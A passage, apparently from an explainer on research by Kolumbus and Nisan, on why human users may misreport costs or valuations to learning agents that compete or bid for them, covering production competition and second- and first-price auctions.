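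| First reports 3/8, second reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/32 | 1/8 and 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/50 | 1/5 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost to its agent makes the agent produce too much for the current market. The rival's agent learns to produce less, which more than makes up for the profit lost by overproducing. But both firms have this incentive, and when both understate their costs, each earns less than if both had told the truth, while customers benefit from a lower price.

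Misreporting doesn't always leave users worse off. In the games Kolumbus and Nisan examine between two users with opposed interests, the users may have a reason to misreport, but in equilibrium both earn what they would have earned by telling the truth. In some other games, both gain by misreporting.

Strategy-proof rules, under which no one gains by misreporting, can lose that advantage when people bid through learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report in a companion paper that when learning agents bid repeatedly, users have a reason to misstate that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and people bidding directly bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best by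 telling their agents the truth. Testing whether an agent faithfully passes on the information it has wouldn't detect this misreporting, because the agent is working from the false value its user gave it.
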